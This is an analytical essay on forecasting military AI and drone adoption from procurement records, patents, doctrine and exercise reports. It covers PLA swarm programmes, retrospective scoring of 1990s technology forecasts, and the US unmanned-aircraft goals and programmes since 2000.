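# Forecasting Military AI Adoption from Procurement Records, Patents, Doctrine and Exercises

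## What adoption means and which public records bear on it

Armies rarely publish a reliable list of the autonomous weapons and AI software their units will have in five years, so analysts who want one have to forecast it. Most of them work from requests for bids, patents, writing on how to fight, and news of exercises, which armies and their suppliers publish for other purposes. Analysts rely on these documents most for China, whose armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), usually restrict information about sensitive equipment.

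A typical forecast predicts whether a given army will field a drone swarm or a targeting aid by a given year. A drone swarm is a group of drones that share data and divide the work, so that one person can direct many. A targeting aid is one kind of decision-support system, which is software that gathers and analyses data and proposes assessments, targets or plans to a human commander. To field a system is to issue it, in working order, to ordinary operational units. Buying it, testing it or showing it on camera does not count.

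A forecast has to be worded so that somebody can later mark it right or wrong, as with "Will at least three ordinary brigades each hold a swarm of fifty drones by the end of 2029?" The question "Will China adopt AI?" is too vague to mark because the answer depends on which stage of a long process the speaker means.

### From interest to routine use

It helps to separate seven stages:

1. Stated interest: officials or officers argue that the army ought to have the thing.
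2. Tender: the army publicly asks for bids to supply it. Americans call this a request for proposal, or RFP.
3. Award: the army names a winning supplier.
4. Prototype: the supplier builds an example that works, at least for the supplier.
5. Trial: someone, often the researchers themselves, tries it in something like field conditions.
6. Fielding: ordinary units receive it.
7. Routine use: those units train with it, repair it, assign people to it and reach for it without a special occasion.

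Strictly speaking, adoption means the last two stages together. The sequence can vary, since a firm may build a prototype before any army asks for one, and an army at war may skip the trial. A system can drop out at any stage.

A claim about Chinese drone swarms can be true at one stage of adoption and unsupported at the next. *Achieving Victory Through Quantity* (McCauley, 2026) shows interest. It summarises a March 2026 article in *PLA Daily*, the military's newspaper, that proposes winning battles with very large swarms. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) identifies a tender, in which the PLA requested a system that could control more than 80 airborne craft at once over more than 200 miles. *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2026) reports a claim by the state-owned electronics group CETC that one person can now control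 a swarm of 96 drones, which is evidence of at least a claimed prototype. *One operator, 200 drones* (Rediff, 2026) describes a trial by the National University of Defence Technology, a PLA-affiliated institution. State television showed the swarm test in January 2026, with researchers watching the drones' status on a screen.

So "China is adopting drone swarms" fairly describes what the PLA wants and what its laboratories test, but none of those four items shows that an ordinary brigade has a swarm. Liang (2026), in *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors*, relays a September article in which CETC's research institute describes China as moving from isolated experiments and small demonstrations to systematic deployment. An analyst should record this as a seller's description of a change still under way.

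The stages are also hard to tell apart in a more open military, where officials can describe the same programme differently. According to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026), the Pentagon meant its Replicator programme to field thousands of uncrewed systems by summer 2025, but one former defence official said only hundreds had been fielded by then. DefenseScoop (2025) quoted a former director of the programme as saying that "hundreds of drones" had been supplied, with "thousands more on contract". A second official, from the same Pentagon unit, called Replicator a "prototype effort" that was passing to the military services.

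Prototypes also don't always become fielded systems on schedule. The Pentagon intends its rapid prototyping and rapid fielding programmes to finish within five years, but GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found in its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) that some of them started with technology that needed longer.

### Why hardware is not enough

An army may fight no better even after a new system reaches its brigades. *Predicting Military Innovation* (Isaacson, Layne and Arquilla, 1999), a briefing that the RAND Corporation prepared for US Army intelligence, gives the example of Iraq. In 1990 Iraq had modern tanks, attack helicopters, night-vision equipment and unmanned aircraft, and many observers expected the allies to suffer heavy casualties. The Iraqi army then did far worse than its inventory suggested. It was weak in doctrine, tactics, intelligence, night training and maintenance,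 which turn equipment into fighting power. The briefing therefore defines military innovation as new concepts of fighting or new means of integrating technology, not as the purchase of technology.

Their framework is a sequence of questions. Does the state have a reason to change, such as a serious threat, ambitions to overturn the existing order, or fewer resources than its rivals? Is its society cohesive enough to supply what the change requires? Do senior officers champion the new approach, and can reformers expect to have successful careers? The answers affect the odds of change but don't determine the outcome by themselves, because the difficulty depends on what the army is trying to do. A strategy that needs trucks and mortars is much easier for an army to carry out than one that needs tanks, aircraft and the supply system behind them. The RAND briefing therefore adds a last step, studying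 the state's military strategy, and lists signposts to it that include doctrinal writings, equipment inventories and training exercises.

Its most useful case for a forecaster is the Chaco War of 1932–1935, between Bolivia and Paraguay. Bolivia had nearly three times Paraguay's population and mobilised manpower, control of the air, and tanks, for which Paraguay had no equivalent. Bolivia knew that Paraguay had bought trench mortars and had protested against the purchase, but its planners took the mortars as a sign that Paraguay could afford nothing better. In fact the mortars, many of them mounted on trucks, suited Paraguay's plan to fight far forward with small, scattered infantry units that cut Bolivian supply lines. Bolivia lost the whole territory. Its planners had misread an accurate procurement record because they counted weapons without asking what sort of war those weapons were for.

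### Who writes the records, and why

An army's purchasing offices write tenders to attract many bidders. Probasco and colleagues think the surprising detail in many PLA requests probably reflects an effort to reach commercial firms outside the traditional defence industry. Many of the requests have small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they are experiments that the buyer half expects to fail. The researchers found no public requests for a major weapons system, and classified purchases do not appear at all. A count of tenders will therefore include many systems that never arrive and miss some of the largest that do. An award notice shows that a named organisation has taken the job, but not whether it delivered something that worked. CSET, the Georgetown University centre behind the tender study, collected 2,857 AI-related award notices from 2023 and 2024, with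 1,560 different winners.

Patents come from the suppliers' side, at the prototype stage or well before it. Engineers and their lawyers write them to get the widest protection that patent examiners will allow, and in universities and state institutes a patent may also impress a promotion board. Neither purpose requires a working machine. In many countries an inventor can obtain a patent without having built the invention or shown that it works, as Freilich and Ouellette (2019) explain in *Science Fiction*. US applicants may even describe experiments that nobody has carried out, with specific numerical results, provided they avoid the past tense. An estimated 17 per cent of the examples in US chemistry and biology patents are of this kind. In a preliminary study of 100 patents that contained only such examples and that scientific authors had cited for a specific point, 99 of the citations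 did not make clear that the result was a prediction. Those figures do not carry over directly to drones or software, and Chinese examiners are more sceptical of the practice than American ones. Still, if trained scientists misread patents in their own field this badly, a defence analyst working from a translation should be careful.

Product claims have a similar weakness, and no examiner reviews them. Xuzhou Shuotai, a small company, advertises a module that lets a small quadcopter recognise targets by itself, and the Foreign Policy Research Institute notes that the firm is probably seeking PLA contracts.

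Doctrine is officially approved guidance on how a force fights. Much of what foreign analysts quote is doctrinal writing, essays by officers and military academics that bind nobody. Officers usually write these essays to persuade other officers to change something, so they have reason to make current practice look inadequate and their proposal look decisive. The *PLA Daily* article on swarms rests on Lanchester's square law, a mathematical model of combat in which, as McCauley notes, a force's strength grows with the square of its number of units. Under that rule, doubling the number of drones is worth as much as making each drone four times as effective. The argument may be sound, but it is not evidence that any unit has the drones. Other *PLA Daily* writers criticize a style of command that the army still uses. According to DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers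 Still Ask First* (2026), they argue that drone warfare moves too fast for China's chain of command and point to Delta, Ukraine's battlefield software, while American analysts doubt that the Communist Party will let officers decide for themselves.

Exercise reports are the last records to appear, at the trial stage or after fielding, and they look most like proof of adoption. Units and military journalists produce them for superiors, who like to see success, and for readers abroad. In August 2026, the PLA's English-language website ran a video of robot dogs and small drones under the label "Robot Warriors" (China Military, *Unmanned Equipment Deployed in Combat Training*, 2026). The caption gives neither the unit nor the number of robots. The Pentagon's 2025 report on China, quoted in DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China's military notes Beijing's progress on LLMs* (2025), accuses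 Beijing of using the timing of two exercises around Taiwan in 2024 to exaggerate the PLA's capabilities through official accounts and fake Taiwanese ones.

Exercise reports are still useful, especially when they show who has the equipment. China Military's *China's state television airs rare footage of PLA anti-drone laser, microwave equipment* (2026) includes praise from a Chinese expert and mentions an "iron triangle" of weapons, but it also identifies a brigade of the 75th Group Army, which puts the equipment closer to fielding than a test run by university researchers would. Exercise reports can also reveal disappointing results, which broadcasters have little reason to invent. Janes, the defence intelligence publisher, analysed Chinese television footage of a drill in which air-defence troops needed both guns and missiles to destroy a swarm of about a dozen commercial-type drones.

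### Checking one record against another

Every record has an author with something to gain, so analysts check a claim against several records, a practice called triangulation. In *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology*, Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith (2017) define it strictly for research on the causes of disease, as combining results from several approaches whose main sources of bias differ and are largely unrelated. Their example of what fails this test is running several statistical methods on one flawed dataset, where the methods agree on an answer that is probably wrong.

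A second source helps only if it could have been right when the first was wrong. Rediff took its report of the January swarm test from the *South China Morning Post*, which took it from state television, which was showing the university's own work, so three outlets carried the story from a single source. The problem is harder to spot when a laboratory files a patent, publishes a paper and bids for a contract on the same system. The documents are separate, but the same people wrote all three and had an interest in making the system sound ready.

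Agreement between sources is stronger evidence when their biases run in opposite directions. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* draws on 59 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022, and many of their authors worried that the PLA trailed the United States in developing and fielding AI. If one of these writers mentions in passing that brigades already have a system, and its manufacturer claims the same, the report is more credible because the writer had no wish to flatter the PLA. Lawlor and colleagues also require that the approaches address the same question and allow for timing. A tender from 2024 and a drill from 2026, for example, may involve different swarms.

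### Counting the errors

A false positive is a system that the analyst expected the army to field but it did not, and a false negative is one that the army fielded but the analyst did not expect. Judging either error also requires the base rate, the share of comparable past cases in which an army fielded the system.

In a hypothetical case, an army issues tenders for 100 AI systems, and five years later ordinary units have ten of them, a base rate of 10 per cent. At the start, an analyst picked 20 systems as likely to be fielded, and eight of them were. With 12 false positives and two false negatives, the analyst was right about 86 systems. A colleague who predicted that none would be fielded was right about 90 but missed all ten that were. The analyst's list was still far more useful, because a system on it had a 40 per cent chance of being fielded, four times the base rate. Which error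 matters more depends on the reader. A commander who may have to face the weapons will accept many false alarms to avoid one surprise, but an official deciding whether to pay for a countermeasure may not.

The base rate also depends on the starting point. Systems that have come through a trial with ordinary troops ought to reach service more often than systems that exist only as a request for bids, so a rate taken from one group will mislead about the other. Calculating a rate also requires counting failures. Isaacson and colleagues built their framework on three successes (Israel, North Vietnam and Paraguay) and acknowledge that it needs further cases, perhaps including failures. Nobody can work out from three successes how many threatened, cohesive armies with reforming generals tried something new and failed. Public records have the same gap, since ministries seldom publicize the cancellation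 of weapons they once showed on television. The only remedy is to go back to old forecasts, including those that proved wrong, and check which systems arrived.

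## How well forecasts made in the 1990s predicted the weapons of 2020

In the 1990s, after the Soviet Union collapsed, several American writers tried to predict the weapons of 2020. Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti, then chief scientist and director of the US Army Research Laboratory, collected these forecasts in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018) and had experts score their accuracy. The average score was 0.76 out of 1. How useful that score is for judging forecasts of what ordinary units will have depends on what the experts counted as a forecast coming true.

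### How the experts marked the forecasts

Kott and Perconti searched for works from 1990 to 2000 that made specific technical predictions for 2020, and kept five. A book by Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution supplied 33 statements, a magazine article 20, a think-tank report 16, a US Army study project 14, and a thriller by an army intelligence officer 12. Merging predictions that appeared in more than one source left 81 statements. They cover technologies such as laser-guided tank rounds, robotic ground scouts, and swarms of armed drones able to destroy many ground targets.

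The researchers left out anything too vague to check, such as a "growing role of information", and anything too secret to check from open sources. They also removed the forecasters' caveats, so a statement that a technology might be available if research went well became a prediction that it would be available.

Ten senior civilian scientists employed by the US Army then marked the statements independently. They could skip subjects outside their expertise, so each statement received between four and ten marks, for a total of 637. Marks ranged from 0 for "not true at all" to 1 for "entirely true", with partial credit in between. When the assessors disagreed, Kott and Perconti chose the prevailing view instead of averaging, and gave extra weight to the assessors who knew the field best and to clear published evidence. Of the 81 statements, 71 received a final mark of exactly 0 or 1.

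A statement was entirely true if open sources showed that, by 2020 and in any technologically developed country, at least one of these conditions held:

- a prototype had reached technology readiness level (TRL) 8, on a scale of 1 to 9, which means that engineers had built a complete system and it had passed its tests;
- somebody was offering the system for sale;
- somebody was using it operationally, even as an experiment.

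The scores differed widely by subject:

| Category | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Sensing and information collection | 0.95 |
| Cyber and electronic warfare | 0.94 |
| Command and control | 0.81 |
| Weapons against targets out of direct sight | 0.75 |
| Protection | 0.67 |
| Vehicles, aircraft and other platforms | 0.66 |
| Weapons against targets in direct sight | 0.50 |

The first three categories, which mostly concern information, contain 38 statements with an average score of 0.87. The other four, which mostly concern physical effects, contain 43 with an average of 0.65. To test whether chance could explain the gap, Kott and Perconti counted every statement with at least half marks as correct, which gave 36 of 38 in the first group and 30 of 43 in the second. If the two groups were equally predictable, a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in 200 tries. When they counted half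 marks as failures, the probability rose to about one in 29. The difference is therefore probably real, but its strength depends on a few borderline cases.

### What 0.76 says about adoption

Kott and Perconti deliberately left fielding out of their assessment. They argued that a new weapon's importance can be observed only in a sizeable war, and that armies often wait for a military need before issuing new technology. A forecaster could therefore be right about the engineering and look wrong only because there was peace. To judge technology separately from politics, they also did not require TRL 9, which calls for successful missions. They reasoned that a system at TRL 8 would be ready for production if war came. They also found readiness easier to judge than adoption, and less subjective.

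The rule suits their purpose, which was to help research managers decide what to fund, but it is much too lenient for predicting what brigades will have. A system could pass as a prototype, the fourth of seven stages from stated interest to routine use. Six of the eight assessors who marked the statement that a tank, gun or mortar would operate unmanned gave it full marks, which one working example in one country was enough to justify. CETC, the Chinese state electronics group, could satisfy the same rule today by putting its 96-drone swarm on sale, even if no brigade bought one.

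The score does put a rough ceiling on adoption. Any system that ordinary units had by 2020 would also have passed, so the share of forecast systems that reached units somewhere in the world can't be much above three-quarters. The share that reached any particular army is probably lower. But the study gives no floor: a fielding rate of 70 per cent and one of 20 per cent would both fit a score of 0.76. (A handful of statements work the other way, because they predicted that something would *not* be available, such as battery-driven battlefield vehicles. For those, presumably, a single example counted against the forecaster.)

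Without a base rate, it is also hard to tell how much skill the score reflects. Some of the predictions, such as the wide use of computers on the battlefield, were almost certain to come true. A well-read officer with no special skill at forecasting might have scored 0.5 or 0.7 on the same list.

Kott and Perconti also did not count false negatives, the weapons that appeared without being forecast. They describe this as perhaps the study's most profound limitation and consider a missed weapon just as serious as a false alarm, since it could leave a country facing a catastrophic surprise. The 0.76 therefore measures how often the forecast systems appeared, but not how many other systems the forecasts missed.

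They also report two more favourable measures. Sixty-six of the 81 statements, or 81 per cent, earned at least half marks, and 72, or 89 per cent, described research that had made significant progress and was still funded. The second measure counts a forecast as a success even if laboratories have worked on the weapon for thirty years without finishing it, and research managers can help make the forecast come true by continuing to fund the work.

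Kott and Perconti (2025), in *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*, restated the result for the NATO Defense College as "76% or better, depending on how an accurate forecast is defined". The "or better" fits the two looser measures, but scoring forecasts by whether the technology was fielded would lower the figure. They recommend such forecasts for managing NATO's research and development, the purpose for which the readiness rule was designed, but the rule is easily left out when the result is retold. Kott (2019), in *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past*, told general readers that the experts had judged whether the predictions "came true", and did not mention readiness levels. The NATO Defense College has since published a more pessimistic view of a related problem. In *Betting on blue*, Connable (2026) argues that the method and data behind forecasts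 for buying equipment are inadequate, at least for land warfare.

### Why other studies report lower scores

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) covered technology forecasts in general and found a much lower success rate. According to Kott and Perconti's summary, 38 to 39 per cent of forecasts looking up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14 per cent of those looking further ahead did.

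Fye's team counted a forecast as successful only if the event happened within 30 per cent of the forecast's time span on either side of the predicted year. Mullins (2018), one of the team, gives an example in a follow-up, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeds if the event happens between 1997 and 2003.

Suppose somebody in 1996 predicted a new guided mortar round for 2020. Fye's team would count the forecast as correct only if the round appeared between about 2013 and 2027, so if a company first sold one in 2005, they would record a failure. Kott and Perconti would record a complete success, because the round existed by 2020.

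The choice of scoring rule also favours some forecasters over others. Fye and colleagues found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. The forecasts from the 1990s relied largely on expert judgment, and Kott and Perconti scored them on whether the predicted developments happened.

The 14 per cent figure may be too low. Mullins applied the same 30 per cent rule to forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead and found that 47 of 128 technology forecasts (37 per cent) succeeded. Across all subjects, including economics and population, the success rate was 34 per cent at ten years, 33 per cent at 11 to 20 years and 36 per cent beyond that, so Mullins did not find the steep decline seen in the earlier study. Still, 37 per cent is only about half of Kott and Perconti's score.

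Mullins also separates success from what she calls realization, which means that the event happened at all. A forecast that flying cars would exist by 2010 came true because somebody had developed one, but a forecast that they would be commonplace by then was wrong. Kott and Perconti's rule, like the first forecast, concerns whether a technology exists, while an analyst of military adoption needs to know whether it is in common use.

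The same forecasts can score very differently depending on how strictly they are marked. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, had a panel mark 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had said in 1967 were very likely by 2000. According to Muehlhauser (2017), who reviewed the exercise for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, eight experts used a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What?", and a forecast passed only if its average was at least "Okay", meaning a good prediction that had materialised. About 45 per cent passed. Hines, who teaches foresight at the University of Houston, later reviewed the same list and found that 49 per cent had clearly occurred and another 25 per cent were close. Half marks for the close ones would raise his score to about 62 per cent, and full marks would raise it to 74, almost Kott and Perconti's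 figure.

The wording of a forecast also affects how accurate it is judged to be. One of the four worst-rated forecasts from 1967 was for ground-based ballistic missile defence that would be "inexpensive and reasonably effective". A comparable forecast on Kott and Perconti's list is only that a system will defend against missiles within a theatre of war, with no standard of price or performance.

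Kahn and Wiener also stated how sure they were, so Muehlhauser could check their confidence as well as their accuracy. They said they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of their list, so on the most natural reading they were hugely overconfident. Kott and Perconti removed the caveats from the forecasts they studied, so they could not run this check, and their data do not distinguish cautious authors from reckless ones.

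Nobody has scored the same list of forecasts under both the readiness rule and the dating rule, so one can only guess how much of the gap comes from the rules. The forecasts also differed in subject and in how carefully researchers had removed the vague ones. Under both rules, however, the studies found that forecasts about computing were more accurate than others. Albright's panel judged about 80 per cent of the forecasts on computers and communication correct, against 50 per cent or less in every other field, including defence. Fye and colleagues found forecasts about computers and robots more accurate than the rest. Albright suggests that forecasters in 1967 could already see computing power rising and its cost falling, and had only to extend the trend. Kott and Perconti also found that forecasts about information technology were more accurate, but they think the reasons are far from obvious.

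### O'Hanlon's marks for his own forecasts

O'Hanlon, whose book supplied the most statements on Kott and Perconti's list, has also marked himself. In 2000 he rated 29 kinds of military technology by how far deployable systems would advance by 2020, after considering the limits of physics, reading the technical literature and consulting weapons laboratories. "Moderate" meant an improvement of up to a couple of tens of per cent, "high" meant perhaps 50 to 100 per cent, and "revolutionary" meant that forces could do important things they could not previously attempt. O'Hanlon, in *A Retrospective on the So-Called Revolution in Military Affairs, 2000-2020*, set those ratings beside the ones he would have given in 2018:

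| Rating in 2000 | Technologies | Unchanged | Raised | Lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 19 | 17 | 2 | 0 |
| High | 8 | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| Revolutionary | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 29 | 19 | 3 | 7 |

He gives himself an A-minus, and by his own marking, his main claim that most military technology would change gradually holds up. He kept both "revolutionary" ratings, for computer hardware and software, but changed all eight "high" ratings. He lowered seven of them to "moderate": chemical sensors, biological sensors, radio communication, laser communication, biological weapons, nonlethal weapons and radio-frequency weapons. He raised the eighth, robotics, to "revolutionary", and moved radar and missiles up from "moderate" to "high".

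Rating all 29 technologies "moderate" would have matched 24 of the revised ratings, five more than O'Hanlon's forecasts matched. But it would have missed every technology that changed quickly, whereas O'Hanlon predicted two of the three revolutions. Here too, counting correct answers favors cautious forecasts. The count also doesn't show that most of O'Hanlon's errors were on technologies he had expected to change fast.

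He lowered ratings when a technology existed but was of little use in the field. Nonlethal devices such as microwave weapons that stop engines do exist, he writes, but soldiers still rely on lethal weapons in almost every tactical setting. He judges that microwave weapons in general made good progress in laboratories but still had very limited capability in the field. Kott and Perconti put the statement that a weapon would deliver a high-power microwave beam in their cyber and electronic warfare group. The eight statements in that group have a mean score of 0.94, so none of them can have been marked an outright failure. Both assessments can be right, because a weapon can work and still be of little use to the units that might carry it.

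O'Hanlon gives two reasons why he underrated robotics. First, he had examined technologies one at a time, so he missed what would happen when small, cheap processors were combined with other improving components in many kinds of machine. Second, the attacks of September 2001 gave the United States urgent uses for drones, including searching for al-Qaeda and carrying out strikes with aircraft that were more expendable and less politically visible than the alternatives. He might have found hints of the combination in the laboratory research of 2000, but he could not have predicted the wars from it.

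This partly supports Kott and Perconti's case for separating technology from politics. Mine-resistant vehicles also support it. O'Hanlon notes that they relied largely on technology that had existed for some time, and that manufacturers built them quickly once the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan created the need. But wartime need does not bring every prototype into service. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* reports that the US Navy cancelled its electromagnetic rail gun in 2021 after 15 years and about $500 million. The gun fired projectiles at hypersonic speeds in tests, but its barrel wore out quickly and ships could not supply enough power. A strict test at TRL 8 ought to catch such engineering faults. The Airborne Laser, a missile-killing laser carried in a modified Boeing 747, had a problem that no readiness level measures. Robert Gates, then defence secretary, objected that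 a fleet of such aircraft would have to circle inside enemy airspace to fire at a missile just after launch.

O'Hanlon's other large miss was the vulnerability of computerised forces to hacking, which he thinks may be the most consequential development of the period. He expected computers to improve but did not adequately foresee that armies would put them into nearly everything with little thought about whether an enemy could gain access to them. Because this was an omission, it did not count against him in Kott and Perconti's study.

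Both misses depended on what armed forces did with a technology once it was available. *Forecasting Change in Military Technology, 2020-2040* (O'Hanlon) calls this the hardest thing to predict, because large organisations respond to combat and bureaucratic politics as well as to what laboratories can offer. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) similarly found that American predictions were significantly less accurate about the effects of new technology than about the technology itself. For 2040, O'Hanlon keeps his 29 categories and adds ten, including AI, quantum computing and offensive cyber operations, and he expects faster change than in the previous two decades. He again rates how far each technology will advance but does not predict which armies will issue it to their units.

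## Unmanned aircraft in the United States: official targets and what was fielded

In 2000, the year O'Hanlon first rated his technologies, the US Congress set two targets for fielding unmanned technology in the defence act for fiscal year 2001, *Public Law 106–398* (U.S. Congress, 2000). The act made it "a goal of the Armed Forces" that by 2010 one-third of the "operational deep strike force aircraft fleet", which attacks targets far inside defended territory, would fly without a pilot on board. By 2015, one-third of "operational ground combat vehicles" were to run without a crew.

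The American record since 2000 suggests that official targets are weaker evidence of what a military will field than they seem. They look like unusually good evidence because the government that sets them also controls the money, and because a target that names a force, a share and a date is easier to check than most analysts' forecasts.

### The one-third goals at their deadlines

Under the act, an unmanned aircraft or vehicle counted only if its operators could recover it and send it out again, which excluded cruise missiles and one-way attack drones. The deep-strike fleet was defined as the F-117 and B-2 stealth aircraft planned for 2010, plus at least 30 unmanned aircraft able to penetrate working air defences. (Thirty drones are a third of a fleet that also has 60 manned aircraft.) The ground goal covered only vehicles the Army would buy through its Future Combat System, a planned family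 of networked vehicles, and not the tanks it already owned.

Congress authorised less money for the goals than a Senate committee first proposed. In May 2000 the Senate Armed Services Committee (2000) announced an extra $246.3 million for unmanned combat vehicles. The final agreement with the House that October, which the committee summarised in *Senate and House Complete Conference on National Defense Authorization Bill* (2000), added $146.0 million. That was less than 0.4 per cent of the $38.9 billion authorised for military research and development. The act also reserved $100 million for demonstration programmes run jointly with DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, and required a report with cost estimates through 2030, but it set no penalty for missing the goals.

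The Pentagon missed the air goal completely. *U.S. Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Gertler, 2012), a Congressional Research Service study, reproduces Pentagon figures from December 2010 that list two unmanned combat aircraft, both Navy aircraft for demonstration only. Observers in 2000 had thought the goal very challenging because the Pentagon had no unmanned deep-strike aircraft, and ten years later no operational squadron had one. The Air Force had made the fraction easier to reach by retiring the F-117 in 2008. That left about 20 B-2s, so ten unmanned aircraft would have been a third of the fleet, though still short of the act's minimum of 30.

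The ground goal can't be scored as Congress defined it. The Army cancelled the Future Combat System in 2009, before any of its manned combat vehicles reached a unit, so by 2015 the fraction in the goal had a denominator of zero. In substance the goal was missed, since ordinary units had no unmanned combat vehicles. An article on CSET's website also calls it missed, but describes it as covering 30 per cent of all Army vehicles, which would include trucks.

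### How the denominator changes the verdict

A loose restatement of the aircraft target can make the failure to meet it look like a success. Gertler found that manned aircraft had fallen from 95 per cent of the US military's total in 2005 to 59 per cent. The counts, which Lawfare also printed, were 7,494 unmanned aircraft and 10,767 manned ones, making the unmanned share 41 per cent. PRI (2012) miscalculated that share as 31 per cent from the same counts, and the House Intelligence Committee, in a report that also drew on Gertler's study, put it at one-third. A reader who only half-remembered the act of 2000 could have taken the committee's figure to mean that Congress's target had been met.

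Most of those drones were Ravens, small reconnaissance aircraft that a soldier launches by hand. The share shrinks quickly as the definition of an unmanned aircraft gets stricter. These figures come from Gertler's counts, with the same 10,767 manned aircraft in every row but the last:

| Unmanned aircraft counted | Number | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| All types | 7,494 | 41% |
| All except the Raven | 2,148 | 17% |
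| All except the Raven and three other portable types | about 800 | 7% |
| Types with strike among their missions | 241 | 2% |
| Deep-strike aircraft in service, as the act defined them | 0 | 0% |

Unmanned aircraft accounted for 8 per cent of military aircraft procurement funds in fiscal year 2011, a figure that excludes small unmanned aircraft.

The 41 per cent figure reflects a real change, because an infantry company that can look over the next hill with its own aircraft fights differently from one that has to ask for somebody else's. A forecaster who ignored small drones would have missed this. But the figure doesn't show whether the Air Force could send an unmanned aircraft through modern air defences, which was what Congress had asked for. A forecaster has to specify the type of aircraft before the results come in, because otherwise almost any prediction about "drones" can be made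 to look right.

### The cancelled combat drone

The Air Force and the Navy ran separate projects to develop the aircraft meant to reach the air goal. According to the Congressional Research Service (2006), the Pentagon decided in December 2002 to merge the projects into the Joint Unmanned Combat Air Systems programme, or J-UCAS. DARPA managed it from October 2003 and handed it to a joint Air Force and Navy office in October 2005.

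J-UCAS appeared to be progressing when a research agency handed it to the services that would fly the aircraft. *Who Killed the Killer Drone* (2006) describes the services taking over "with great fanfare" in November 2005 and the next defence budget splitting the programme two months later. On 12 January 2006, before the official announcement, *Killer Drone, Dead; New Bomber Lives* (2006) relayed a report by the trade newsletter Inside Defense that the Pentagon had cancelled J-UCAS and would start work on a new long-range strike aircraft instead. The Pentagon made the official announcement in February, when it turned what was left of J-UCAS into a Navy programme and asked for $239 million to continue the research.

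Gertler blames growing requirements, which turned J-UCAS from a fairly modest aircraft into a large, long-range one with a heavy payload and raised its cost. GAO also noted funding cuts and changes of leadership since 2003. But the programme would have missed the 2010 deadline even without these troubles, because its schedule left the decision on whether to develop an operational aircraft until about 2012. An analyst who compared that schedule with the act in 2004 could have judged the goal very unlikely to be met.

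The Pentagon responded by setting a higher target. *Unmanned Combat Air Systems* (Weatherington, 2006), a Pentagon briefing on that year's defence review, includes a slide with both the instruction to restructure J-UCAS and the expectation that about 45 per cent of the future long-range strike force would be unmanned. The eventual bomber, the B-21, carries a crew. The Navy flew its demonstrators and landed one on an aircraft carrier in 2013, but never issued the type to an operational squadron.

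In this case the demonstrators followed the target, but the outcome was determined by the budget, and nothing in the test flights indicated what it would be.

### The Predator and Reaper

The armed drones that American forces did field began less ambitiously, with the Predator, a slow surveillance aircraft that could stay up for about a day. Experience with drones in the Gulf War of 1991 led the Pentagon to speed up the Predator's development, and it first served over the Balkans, where it watched roads for weapons movements. Gertler writes that in 1996 the House Armed Services Committee supported legislation directing the Pentagon to arm it, but the Pentagon opposed the idea. The Air Force did not test-fire a missile from a Predator until February 2001. The United States used armed Predators in the war in Afghanistan that autumn and fielded the larger Reaper later in the decade.

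Congress was therefore the first to point publicly to an armed Predator, about five years before one existed. The trial came next, followed by combat and then the big budgets. Pentagon spending on unmanned aircraft rose from $284 million in fiscal year 2000 to $2.1 billion in 2005, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2005). It was $3.3 billion by 2010. The inventory grew from 167 aircraft in 2002 to more than 3,000 by February 2006, when GAO found about 2,000 of them supporting operations in Iraq.

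Someone watching for tenders and competitive trials would have noticed much of this late. The Congressional Research Service describes demand from the field as "essentially unconstrained". Commanders used urgent-needs money to bring new drones into the theatre without lengthy procurement, and troops learned there what the aircraft could do. This partly reversed the usual order, since drones were fielded before the trials that should have justified fielding them.

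Accident records were also a misleading indicator of adoption. In 2004 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, warned that high accident rates might hold back the wide fielding of drones. In 2005 the Predator had 20 serious accidents per 100,000 flying hours, compared with 4.1 for the F-16 fighter. The services bought drones anyway. A crash cost millions of dollars but put no pilot at risk, and by 2009 the Predator's rate had fallen to 7.5.

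Congress was right about the armed Predator and wrong about the deep-strike drone, probably because arming the Predator meant adding a missile to an aircraft that already flew, while deep strike needed a new aircraft that could survive modern air defences. *Thinking About the U.S. Military's Next Generation UAS Force* (2013) attributes the American expansion to relatively affordable aircraft, many of them based on existing demonstration programmes, for use where the enemy could not seriously contest the sky. The wars after 2001 were fought in such places. O'Hanlon raised his rating for robotics to "revolutionary" partly because of those wars, but no urgent need arose for a drone that could reach targets behind a first-class air defence.

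### What the roadmaps added

The Pentagon also published its own forecasts in roadmaps for unmanned aircraft, issued in April 2001, December 2002 and August 2005. Later editions added ground and sea systems. Each edition covered roughly the next 25 years. Congress had pressed for a roadmap because it was concerned that enthusiasm for drones was outpacing any clear plan.

The first roadmap appeared two months after the Predator's missile test, too late to give early warning of an armed Predator. The later roadmaps are hard to score because they consist largely of general aims. In the edition for 2007 to 2032, the Department of Defense set goals such as closer cooperation between the services, but left the methods, measures and assignments for reaching them to future versions.

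The Department of Defense's *FY 2009-2034 Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap* (2009) projected that total spending on unmanned aircraft would fall from $3.03 billion in fiscal year 2011 to $2.62 billion in 2013, according to figures Gertler reproduces. For 2012 it projected $2.63 billion for research and procurement, but the Pentagon requested $3.9 billion. The two figures may not cover exactly the same programmes, but a forecaster who trusted the roadmap would have expected a decline only three years ahead, when spending was in fact booming.

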